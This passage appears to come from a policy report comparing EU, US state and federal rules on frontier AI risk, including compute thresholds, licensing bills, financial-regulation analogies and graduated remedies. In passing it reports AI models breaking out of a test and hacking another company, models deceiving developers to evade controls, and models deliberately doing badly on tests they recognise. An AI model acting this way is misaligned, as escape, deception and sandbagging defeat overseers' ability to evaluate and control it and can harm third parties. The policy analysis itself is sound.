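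The weakest part of this argument is the claim that clear rules attract investment. Most private AI investment goes to the United States, which has no comparable federal law. For the reasons Bradford gives, that doesn't prove that regulation drives investment away, but it does show that whatever clarity the European rules offer has not been enough to attract it. Some of the rules are also still unclear. Developers do not know how far the AI Act covers models in testing, or how much risk the Commission will let them accept.

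A country that sets emission standards for cars usually applies them to imports as well, so foreign manufacturers gain no advantage in that market. The AI Act works in the same way. Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models* that the Commission's powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters. An American developer therefore can't gain an advantage over a French one in the EU by ignoring the systemic-risk duties.

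A large foreign developer can spread the cost of compliance over much larger sales, and it can leave Europe if the rules become too expensive, whereas a European company can hardly abandon its home market. In July 2025 Mistral, the French company that is Europe's best-known model developer, joined dozens of large European companies in asking the EU to delay important parts of the AI Act for two years. About a week later it agreed to sign the Code of Practice. It evidently wanted more time but did not see the code as a reason to stop building large models.

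## American state laws and federal bills on catastrophic AI risk

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that work much like the EU's systemic-risk duties but cover fewer models and a narrower range of harm. Under all three, the developer decides whether to release a model. Members of Congress have since proposed rules aimed at the same harms, some of which would give that decision to federal officials.

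### What the three states require

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. An expert working group then recommended transparency and reporting, and Senator Scott Wiener amended another bill, SB 53, to include its findings, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Newsom signed SB 53, which is less strict than SB 1047, on 29 September 2025. New York enacted the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December, and lawmakers later amended it to bring it closer to California's law. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026, borrowing many of its core duties from the California and New York laws, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

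California and New York define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. A cluster of 20,000 chips that could reach the EU's threshold in two weeks would need almost five months to reach the one in California and New York. In all three states, the heaviest duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", a company with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

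Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* points out that New York also shares California's definition of catastrophic risk. Both states define it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that arises in certain ways, such as when the model helps someone make a biological weapon, carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's control. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that California excludes risks from already public information and lawful federal government activity. A model that misled millions of voters would fall outside the definition, although manipulation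 on that scale is one of the four risks that signatories of the EU's code must always examine.

Large developers have to write, publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they also publish a report on its intended uses, its restrictions and the results of their risk assessments. If a developer's framework says it will not release a model that gives a beginner substantial help with a biological weapon, and it releases one anyway, the state can fine it for breaking its own rule. The state has much less to enforce when a developer writes a looser rule.

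The laws differ mainly in their deadlines and in Illinois's requirement for audits.

| Law | In force from | Usual deadline for reporting an incident | Who receives the report | Yearly outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | No |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | No |
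| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 (frameworks and audits from January 2028) | 72 hours | The emergency management agency and the attorney general | Yes |

California and Illinois shorten the deadline for reporting an incident to 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Large developers in Illinois must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). These summaries inform state officials about risks from internal use, which it is unclear whether the EU's AI Act covers.

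The fines are small for companies of this size. California can fine a company up to $1 million for a violation. New York originally planned fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment cut these to $1 million and $3 million. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.01 percent of revenue, while the EU could fine it up to 3 percent.

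### Start-ups, universities and permits

Most start-ups and university laboratories fall outside these laws because they cannot afford to train a frontier model. Reaching the computing threshold would take 145 days on 20,000 chips, or about 70 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $140 million, excluding staff. A start-up that adapts someone else's model also stays outside SB 53 unless it uses that much computing power itself. A start-up that trains a frontier model but earns less than $500 million must publish a basic report on the model and report incidents, but it does not need a safety framework.

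SB 53 also provides for a consortium to design CalCompute, a public computing service for AI research, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. If California funds the service, university groups could gain access to hardware that only companies can now afford.

None of the three laws requires a permit. A developer in California can publish its report and release the model on the same day, and the officials who receive its risk summaries cannot hold back the release. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic released Fable and when OpenAI planned to launch GPT-5.6. The federal government withdrew Fable and delayed GPT-5.6, but SB 53 gave California no power to do either.

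### The first year of SB 53

The summer's incidents exposed a gap in the reporting duty under California's SB 53. A developer must report losing control of a model if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. It must also report a model that deceives it to get around controls, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. When OpenAI's models broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face in July, nobody reported any injuries. Whether the law required a report therefore probably depends on whether the models deceived OpenAI in the process, even though the target was another company.

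In September 2026, nine months after SB 53 took effect, more than a dozen advocacy groups complained to Senate leaders that AI companies had not been fully transparent about losing control of unreleased models. In their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they added that neither the public nor lawmakers can tell whether companies follow their own safety commitments. The groups were campaigning for stricter rules, and their letter does not specifically discuss SB 53. But California's disclosure law had evidently not satisfied them, even though several leading developers have their headquarters in the state.

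From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly anonymised summary of the incident reports it receives. A very low number of reports could mean that little went wrong or that the definition of a reportable incident is too narrow, so outsiders will need to compare the summary with incidents that became public in other ways.

SB 53 probably places only a modest extra burden on large developers. Most leading companies had published safety policies before it took effect, and those that signed the EU's code do similar work for European officials. A useful estimate of the burden would count only the staff hours and delays that the law added to this work.

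### Whether disclosure can stop a dangerous release

The groups that wrote to the Senate argue that transparency will remain inadequate unless the government sets binding standards, because companies otherwise write the rules for their own products. They are largely right about the state laws. A developer could openly accept a high level of risk, follow its own framework exactly, and release a dangerous model without violating those laws.

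Disclosure can still discourage such a release. Customers, insurers and journalists can read the framework, and employees can cite it if managers ignore it. But these pressures depend on honest reporting, and a company that badly needs revenue may accept some bad publicity and a $1 million fine.

Illinois tries to make the reports more reliable through audits, which Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. An auditor could find, for example, that a company skipped a test it had promised to run. Compliance audits do less about a framework that was too weak to begin with. Federal action may also bring audits sooner than the Illinois law does. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until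 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

### Different rules in different states

Businesses worry that each state will add its own requirements. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) say in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the Illinois law adds to an emerging patchwork. Representative Scott Peters used the phrase "fifty-state patchwork" when he backed a federal bill, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, a statement from the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte.

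The complaint is weak for the three existing laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that they are similar enough to amount to a national standard, since developers will operate their models in all three states. A company that reports every incident within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day limit. The main extra cost is Illinois's audit, and a company needs only one set of auditors.

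The complaint about duplication could become stronger. Pozza, Scott and White point out in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that New York's new office can write further rules, and other states might define an incident or an acceptable auditor differently. According to Davis Polk's *New York Joins California*, the office can accept federal rules on incident reporting as an alternative to its own, which could reduce the duplication.

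Congress could remove the problem by overriding state laws, but it might replace them with weaker rules. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state laws. By December, none of the three main federal proposals would override stronger state rules.

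### Developers that the thresholds miss

A company's revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous its AI models are. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the LessWrong forum, mentions Safe Superintelligence, a start-up worth $32 billion. A company like this could train a very powerful model with investors' money and avoid the states' heaviest duties as long as its revenue stayed low. Lawmakers chose a revenue test to protect small businesses, but spending on AI development would better measure whether a company can afford to comply.

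De Mooy warns that developers can keep a training run just under the compute threshold, that more efficient methods can produce the same capability with less computing power, and that adjustments after training can make a model more dangerous while using too little computing power to cross the threshold. She would keep compute as a first screen and add tests for dangerous capabilities. She also points out that rules for single models miss the risks that arise when many AI agents work together and share tools and data.

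The federal FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, would let officials raise its compute and revenue thresholds by regulation, but not lower them as training methods improve. This would protect small companies from new duties, but it is backwards as a safety measure, because efficiency gains steadily reduce the compute needed to produce dangerous capabilities.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan wrote the FRONTIER Act as a follow-up to their June draft. Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte does not formally sponsor the new version. The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines catastrophic risk almost the same way California does but gives the government much more power.

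A large developer would have to file a yearly statement with the Commerce Department about its owners and contacts to build, release or operate a frontier model. This requirement resembles licensing, except that officials would have no stated discretion to refuse a complete statement. The fine for operating without a filed statement would be $10,000 a day.

Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a verifier licensed by the department. At least every six months, the verifier would judge whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which the bill defines as one outweighed by the model's expected benefits. If verifiers simply compared expected benefits with expected losses, a model with $20 billion in expected benefits would pass despite a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion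 disaster (an expected loss of $10 billion), a risk many people would call unacceptable.

If the verifier found an "imminent catastrophic risk", it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use, with or without such a referral. Releases would not need the verifier's approval.

A final order would need a written finding with facts and reasons, whereas Lutnick's letter to Anthropic in June did not explain his concern. The order would also have to state the conditions for lifting it and any steps the developer could take to fix the problem. The secretary could limit an order to certain users or uses, so the department would have less justification for shutting out everyone.

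The finding may be easier to make than it sounds, however. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material possibility. Read literally, this covers a disaster that is not close, as long as the risk of it exists now. The secretary could also issue a provisional order, which would take effect as soon as the developer received it. A review under the bill could set aside, limit or suspend the order, but customers would already have lost the model.

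The secretary would have to consult a new under secretary for AI security but could ignore the advice. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong post, points out that the secretary would appoint this official without Senate confirmation. The main technical adviser would therefore owe the job to the person who makes the decision.

Hashim and colleagues call the revised bill the least prescriptive of the three main proposals, because it contains no binding federal safety standards. It would still let the government block dangerous models.

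### The MONITOR Act

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime in which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model. They say it would in effect formalise the Trump administration's existing voluntary review. Independent organisations would verify the models, so the government would not do all the testing itself.

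The FRONTIER Act lets a model go on sale unless the secretary finds a reason to stop it, while the MONITOR Act keeps it off the market until the regulator approves it. Harmless models would therefore also have to wait under the MONITOR Act, and a shortage of verifiers could delay a release even if nobody suspected a problem.

A public licensing law could still improve on the current arrangement, because officials would act under a statute that developers could read. It would be more likely to do so if it included De Mooy's time limit, with release by default when the limit expires, and the right she proposes to appeal to a different authority. A short deadline with release by default would prevent a regulator from blocking a model simply by not deciding, and approval might then burden a developer little more than ordinary testing does.

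Licensing also assumes that examiners can recognise a safe model. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article supporting the June draft, argues that the necessary tests do not exist yet and that nobody knows how much testing is enough to call a system safe. The article uses this to defend competing private verifiers over a single government laboratory. The same uncertainty is a problem for any approval requirement, since officials would have to approve models they could not vouch for or hold them back indefinitely. Supporters of licensing can fairly reply that not knowing whether a model is safe is a reason to wait, especially if the developer plans to publish its weights.

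Proposals to control release by law predate the summer's incidents. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed requiring developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to join a federal testing programme and hand over any material requested, including code and weights. According to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), nobody could release such a model without complying, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day.

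### The SAFE AI Act draft

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with formal support from both parties. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline on 19 November 2026 and a discussion draft soon after. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) proposes civil penalties, due process for developers and freedom for states to go further.

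Hashim and colleagues consider this proposal the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The secretary could also use a separate emergency power to stop a model that posed what Jacobs calls "a serious and immediate danger". Developers would be liable if their models took unintended actions against third parties.

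The draft could affect research more than any other proposal here. The Commerce Department's testing centre could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, or to keep a set level of human oversight over their development. In effect, it could ban fully automated AI research. Supporters want this because AI systems that improve their successors might quickly become too capable for people to control. But a limit on growth would slow useful work, and officials could not enforce it without a reliable way to measure capability.

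The emergency power would begin almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months. The government would therefore have its most disruptive power long before it had the standards and inspectors that might make using it unnecessary. METR found that the length of task AI models can complete was doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would be 32 times as long after 18 months.

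In September, Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that senators had discussed letting the Commerce Secretary ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The draft bill would also let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

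None of these proposals is law. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, so sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them. Developers are also lobbying for their own versions. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that a leaked draft Anthropic had shown to lawmakers was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now.

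### Hazard levels and resident examiners

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a short anonymous policy document from November 2026, uses methods from nuclear safety and biology. It proposes that federal science, defence, intelligence and health agencies agree on a scale of hazard levels for AI models, with required safeguards for each level, and publish it within six months. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control.

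Federal examiners would work permanently inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, as they do at large banks and nuclear power plants. They would have full access to models and facilities but could examine only national security matters, not business decisions or the content that models produce. AI for high-risk military and intelligence missions would need a documented risk assessment and independent testing before use.

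Resident examiners could make oversight faster, because they would already know a model well when the developer wanted to release it. But they would take up engineers' time, and examiners who spend years at one company may come to see problems the way the company does.

The document does not let examiners block a commercial release or let developers appeal a hazard level. The levels could still delay a release, because a company whose security is too weak for its model's level would presumably have to improve it first. The document also has no procedure for moving a model to a lower level, the same omission that has kept pathogens in the strictest American tier.

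### The same harm with different remedies

The proposals aim at similar disasters but would treat a developer on the day of release very differently.

| Law or proposal | Power over a release | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| The three state laws | None | Not applicable |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | The secretary can suspend or restrict a model | On a finding of imminent catastrophic risk, which can be preliminary at first |
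| MONITOR Act | The developer needs approval | Before the release of any advanced model it covers |
| SAFE AI Act draft | The secretary can block a release or order an emergency halt | If the model seems unacceptably dangerous, or poses a serious and immediate danger |
| November framework | None stated for commercial models | Not applicable |

California's law and the July FRONTIER Act define catastrophic risk in nearly the same words, but California requires developers to describe how they manage such a risk, while the federal bill could let the Commerce Secretary shut the model down. A law limited to catastrophic risk can therefore still carry severe remedies. The MONITOR Act is also narrow in subject, yet it would impose the strictest routine control of these measures, a ban on releasing a model without prior permission.

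Because their scope is narrow, none of these proposals would require a company that doesn't build frontier models, such as a firm that makes scheduling software for dentists, to apply for anything. But if the firm's software runs on a frontier model, the firm would have to wait for the next version while the developer sought approval, and it could lose the current version overnight if the secretary issued an emergency order.

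## How the cases compare, and how oversight can be limited to systemic risks

The security regimes differ from one another as much as the state laws differ from the federal bills. The table compares all seven cases and shows the satellite and encryption controls as they were before their reforms.

| Case | Trigger | Who decides | Remedy | Are the rules public? | Route of appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
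| June 2026 export order | A letter naming two models | Commerce Secretary | A licence for every foreign user | No published standard | A lawsuit, which ended without a ruling |
| Federal review before release | Score on a classified hacking test | NSA director | Early government access, then a limited release | The order is, the framework is not | None |
| Pathogen rules | Being on a list | Federal agencies | Registration, vetting and inspection | Yes | No published standard for moving to a lower tier |
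| Satellite controls | Being on the munitions list | State Department | A licence for each export | Yes, but hard to interpret | Only Congress could take satellites off the list |
| Encryption controls | Mainly key length | State Department, later Commerce | A licence, or a weaker product | Partly | No court review of a refusal |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP, or designation | The developer, then the Commission | Duties, fines and, in extreme cases, withdrawal | Yes | Reassessment, a hearing and the courts |
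| State laws on catastrophic risk | 10^26 operations in two states, plus revenue for the heaviest duties | The developer | Fines | Yes | The courts |

### Purpose or design

Different rules with the same security purpose imposed very different burdens, which suggests that the purpose itself did not cause them. When a single review replaced most encryption licences, the burden fell sharply, although officials still examined products before export. Likewise, the same worry about hacking led to a shutdown for Anthropic's customers but only a 13-day wait for most of OpenAI's.

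Much of the damage came from vague criteria for when rules apply, restrictions based on nationality, and all-or-nothing remedies. One supplier of satellite parts turned away a sale because it could not tell what the rules covered. In its letter to Anthropic, the Commerce Department restricted every foreigner and every request because of one method of bypassing the safeguards.

However, the purpose does influence the design of oversight. Officials who fear foreign adversaries will naturally consider nationality, and officials who fear helping attackers will want to keep their criteria secret. A regulator worried about a faulty model has less reason to do either. The comparison is also rough, because it covers only seven cases and the government relaxed its satellite and encryption controls after foreign suppliers had become more capable, when strict rules were probably achieving less. The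 two systemic-risk regimes look lenient partly because the EU has barely used its stronger powers and the states have no power to stop a release. A security purpose seems to make burdensome designs more likely, but it does not require them.

Nationality rules are probably the easiest of these faults to correct for staff. Khawam and Schnabel (2026), in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, argue that American laboratories could keep recruiting abroad if they vetted people according to the risk they posed. The pathogen rules already work roughly like this. Vetting can take months, but it affects fairly few people. No company could vet hundreds of millions of customers this way, so controls on customers would have to be based on dangerous behaviour instead of nationality.

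### Training compute as a trigger

For a standard language model, a developer can estimate training compute in advance with the approximation

*C* ≈ 6*ND*,

where *C* is the compute in FLOP, *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model, mostly weights) and *D* is the number of tokens, or short pieces of text, in the training data. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the model processes a token. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many operations, which gives six in total. Officials can check the answer against the number of chips the developer used and for how long, and they do not need to know anything about what the model can do.

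The main objection is that compute is becoming a worse guide to capability. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), gives the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, which outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding in 2024, although it almost certainly used less than 10^26 operations in training. Part of its strength came from the time it spent reasoning before each answer, which the formula does not count.

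They also describe how hard it will be to define training compute. A developer may use one model to write training data for another, restart a failed run, or let a model keep learning after release. Two states could adopt the same compute threshold and still disagree about whether it covers a particular model, because they count the compute used in these cases differently.

Gupta and Reddie (2026) make a more radical criticism in *The LLM Mirage*. They argue that American policy uses compute to measure how useful a system would be as a weapon, and that this measure is often wrong. Some military applications do not require a frontier model. The Ukrainian military uses models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on chips roughly 14 times less powerful than Nvidia's H200. Someone in China created a set of images, called Zhousidun, for training a small model to find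 the radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers.

These examples are strong evidence against relying on compute to keep military AI from an adversary. They are weaker evidence against the EU's or California's threshold, because neither law is meant to control drone targeting. A small image-recognition model can help sink a ship, but it is unlikely to spread harm through an economy. The o1-mini example is a bigger problem for these laws, because o1-mini was a general-purpose model of the kind they are supposed to cover.

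Gupta and Reddie also blame the reliance on compute for unstable policy. The Commerce Department never defined the misuse it wanted to prevent, so officials could drop the AI Diffusion Rule by citing the burden on industry. In December 2025, the administration let approved Chinese customers buy H200-class chips in return for a share of the revenue. A clearer definition would have made officials explain what had changed about the danger, but it might not have stopped them, since an administration that wants to sell chips can usually justify doing so.

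### Tested capability

A rule based on tests would measure the danger directly. Gupta and Reddie want testers to check whether a system can complete a harmful task, such as writing a working exploit in a sealed environment. They point out that the well-known Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark mostly measures what a model knows. A model might answer detailed questions about a nerve agent's ingredients but be unable to design a workable way to make the agent. With good tests, a rule could cover a small model that is dangerous and exempt a large one that is harmless.

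But nobody can know whether the rule applies to a model until someone tests it. Requiring every developer to test would burden thousands of harmless projects. If testing is optional, Ball and Ramakrishnan warn, developers will have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities. Test results may also be misleading, because models can deliberately do badly on tests they recognise, according to research cited in Mehta's *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026). Gupta and Reddie accept that a central testing system could become a bottleneck and that developers might train their models to suit the tests.

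A broad definition of danger could also bring ordinary software under the rule. Gupta and Reddie propose a definition of AI weaponisation that includes psychological harm and any system that could create an asymmetric advantage in conflict, and they apply it even to logistics. They intend to exclude routine commercial uses, but an official could read the definition as covering them.

A government should therefore have evidence of what a model can do before stopping its release. If it only wants to know who is building very powerful models, a trigger that is easier to measure is enough.

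### Company size

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead of individual models. Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare AI companies with banks, whose products change quickly and can become dangerous overnight if management fails. A medicine, by contrast, usually stays as safe as when it left the factory, so regulators can approve it as a product.

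A company rule can cover dangers that have little to do with any one model, such as an employee who sabotages safety systems or a thief who steals a new training method. It also avoids arguments about when an update becomes a new model. The company could report every few months on major new abilities it had found, and immediately if it planned a change likely to cause a large jump in abilities. Small companies would have no duties, and officials could concentrate on a handful of large ones.

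A spending test could also cover a company like Safe Superintelligence, which the states' revenue test may miss. A company might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold, but courts already know how to treat connected companies as one, and there are so few frontier developers that such a split would be obvious.

The more serious weakness is that small developers may eventually build models capable of great harm. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this. They still think the largest companies would need special rules even then, because the most advanced models would pose dangers that others did not. That seems right, but rules for the largest companies would not cover dangerous models built by small developers.

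### Use

Rules based on use apply where harm happens. A bank that uses AI to refuse loans can hurt people even if the model is small and old, and the model's developer cannot know enough about the bank's customers to prevent the harm. In principle, rules based on use also leave developers free to experiment.

Yet they affect far more businesses than the other triggers. Ball and Ramakrishnan examine HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments when AI materially affected decisions about jobs, loans and other services. The bill covered many small steps before the final decision, so a company that advertised a job on social media might have needed an assessment because an algorithm determines who sees the advertisement. Ordinary users would have had to answer technical questions that even AI researchers find difficult.

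Rules about how AI is used are also poorly suited to the risks considered here. If a model has learned during training to deceive people, a firm that uses it to schedule appointments has little chance of noticing. Lawmakers may have good reasons to regulate lending or hiring, but doing so brings oversight into ordinary commerce.

### Three developers under four regimes

Suppose that a start-up trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, and a large company with billions in revenue trains one with 1 trillion parameters on 40 trillion tokens. Their training compute is

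start-up: 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

large company: 6 × (1 × 10^12) × (4 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP

A university lab takes an open-weight model the same size as the start-up's and trains it further on 1 billion tokens of medical text. This adds 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP, less than 0.01% of what the start-up used.

| Regime | Start-up | Large company | University laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
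| EU AI Act | Basic duties for general-purpose models, unless the Commission designates it | Systemic-risk duties | No duties while the work is purely research |
| California's SB 53 | No duties | Safety framework, model reports and incident reports | No duties |
| Federal review | Depends on a secret hacking score | Depends on a secret hacking score | Unlikely to apply, but the threshold is secret |
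| An order like June's | A licence for every foreign user, or a shutdown | A licence for every foreign user, or a shutdown | Loses any closed model the order names, but probably keeps weights already public |

All three can calculate where they stand under the EU's and California's compute thresholds, but none can do so under the American security measures. The order would probably hurt the start-up most. Anthropic could still sell its older models while Fable was unavailable, but a start-up with one product would have no income until the government lifted the order. If the laboratory had not yet published its adapted weights, an order that covered them could stop its foreign students from working with them.

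The calculation also shows how arbitrary compute thresholds can be. If the start-up trained the same model on 24 trillion tokens, the model would just cross the EU's threshold. The large company's figure applies only if its model uses every parameter for every token, but many very large models use only some of their parameters at a time. If this one used 50 billion per token, its training compute would be 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so it would still fall under the EU's systemic-risk rules, but California would no longer treat it as a frontier model.

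### How financial regulators choose companies

Financial regulators have the most experience in identifying companies that could endanger a whole system. After the 2008 crisis, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of American financial regulators. The council can put a nonbank financial company under the Federal Reserve's supervision.

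*MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*, a 2016 opinion of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia about a large insurance company, describes the process in detail. To be designated, a company must have at least 85 percent of its revenue or assets come from finance. The council must then find that the company's financial distress, or the nature of its business, could threaten the country's financial stability. It considers ten factors set by Congress, including the company's debts, its links with other large firms and how closely other agencies already regulate it. A designated company faces limits on borrowing and must plan how it could fail without wider damage.

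The council looks at three ways trouble might spread. Creditors may lose money, a rushed sale of assets may push down prices, or customers may lose a service they cannot easily replace. The third is the closest parallel to the risk from AI, since thousands of firms may depend on one developer's model. For MetLife, however, the council relied only on the first two.

By 2016 the council had designated four companies (AIG, GE Capital, Prudential and MetLife), and only MetLife sued, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2016). The council had studied MetLife thoroughly. Its staff met the company's representatives 12 times and received more than 21,000 pages from the company between July 2013, when the council told MetLife it was under consideration, and December 2014, when the council voted nine to one to designate it.

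Judge Rosemary Collyer nevertheless struck down the designation in March 2016. She found that the council had abandoned, without admitting it, its own published guidance on whether it would consider how vulnerable MetLife was to distress and on what counted as a threat to financial stability. She also found that the council had considered the benefits of designation but deliberately ignored its cost to MetLife. She did not decide that MetLife was safe. The council appealed, then settled the case in January 2018, according to an encyclopedia entry on *MetLife Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*.

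Her ruling would not bind a court in an export case, which involves a different statute. But Congress could write both principles into an AI law, so that an agency had to follow its published criteria and weigh the costs before restricting a model. Neither principle would require the agency to prove that disaster was likely, but the agency would have to explain its decision to a judge, which the Commerce Department did not have to do in June.

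In March 2026, the council itself proposed to weigh costs in future, in guidance published in the Federal Register (2026). The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) notes that this is consistent with the MetLife decision. Under the proposal, the council would first try to address risky activities across the whole market, and would designate a company only if that was not enough. It would also identify steps the company could take to avoid designation. Identifying such steps would suit AI too, because a developer can sometimes fix a flaw in days.

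Finance also shows that an agency whose powers cover only "systemic risk" can change what the term means. The council issued guidance in 2012 and replaced it in 2019 and 2023, and the new proposal mostly returns to the 2019 version. It would raise the level of damage that counts as a threat and treat undue regulatory burdens as a possible source of financial instability. Legislators who want narrow oversight would do better to define the harm themselves, as California did by setting numerical thresholds for casualties and damage.

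Designation can also be slow. The council took 17 months to decide about MetLife after notifying the company. At the pace METR measured, AI time horizons would grow about 26-fold in that time. This is a good reason to designate companies instead of models, since a large developer will probably still be large when the decision is made.

### Borrowing from bank regulation

Mehta proposes applying much more of financial regulation to AI. Just as banks must hold more capital when they take more risk, AI laboratories would have to do more testing, isolate their systems better or deploy more slowly when their models are riskier. The strictest requirements would apply to "systemically important" AI institutions, meaning laboratories whose failure or compromise would seriously affect the rest of the sector. Laboratories could challenge this status in court. The proposal initially covers only models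 that laboratories use internally.

One of its measures, called effective compute-at-risk, is

ECAR = *C* × *A* × *R*.

*C* is effective training compute, and *A* and *R* are scores from 0 to 1 for how independently the model can act and how many people and systems it can reach. Suppose the large company's model scores 0.5 for independence and 0.8 for reach. Its ECAR is then 9.6 × 10^25. If the start-up's model scores 1 for independence but only 0.01 for reach, its ECAR is 6.3 × 10^22, about 1,500 times lower.

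That ranking makes sense if the worry is a faulty model that spreads errors through the economy. It makes much less sense if the start-up's model can teach a customer to produce a dangerous virus, because that one user could then cause a catastrophe alone. The measure is better suited to systemic risk in the financial sense than to most of the disasters addressed in American law.

A more promising idea is a central office that would collect reports from all the laboratories. If the same trick got past the safeguards of two companies' models in one month, this office could see the pattern when neither company could. It would place few demands on ordinary customers, and it would address a danger that rules for single models don't cover.

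Mehta acknowledges that the comparison with banks has limits. An AI laboratory's dangers do not appear on a balance sheet that an accountant could check, investors do not constantly price them, and no central bank can rescue the system if a model escapes. As a result, the scores could make oversight look more precise than it is. Mehta also warns that officials could misuse the reports to pressure laboratories they dislike, and suggests legal limits on how they use the data. After the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, developers would have reason to insist on those limits before agreeing to share anything.

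### Remedies short of a shutdown

Rasser, a vice president at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a national security think tank, proposes four levels of response to a security problem in a model:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| A narrow way past the safeguards | A fix and monitoring |
| Moderate help for people who want to misuse the model | Narrower access, conditions on release and better records of use |
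| A high-risk ability whose safeguards users can bypass | Temporary restrictions, controlled access and a required fix |
| An acute threat to national security | An emergency order and a classified review |

Officials and Anthropic would still have disagreed about which level applied to Fable, but the affair ended with a new classifier and promises to monitor for misuse, the mildest response in the table. If officials had started with that response, or had restricted only cybersecurity requests while Anthropic worked on the classifier, most customers would hardly have noticed.

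A new agency would make these decisions. For urgent threats, it would have 72 hours to check the claim and could then issue a temporary order. The order would lapse unless the agency obtained independent confirmation and issued a written decision within 30 days. Courts could review the result. An order could last longer than June's 18-day shutdown before the written decision was due, so the deadlines would protect customers less than choosing a narrow remedy would.

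Rasser would build the agency around the Commerce Department's existing testing centre, which has about 30 staff, and give its leaders fixed terms so that a commerce secretary could not replace them at will. He mentions a budget of $100 million a year and wants Congress to provide it, since an agency funded by fees from AI companies might be reluctant to anger them. He also suggests several competing outside evaluators, limits on officials moving to jobs in the industry, and an expiry date for the agency unless Congress renews it.

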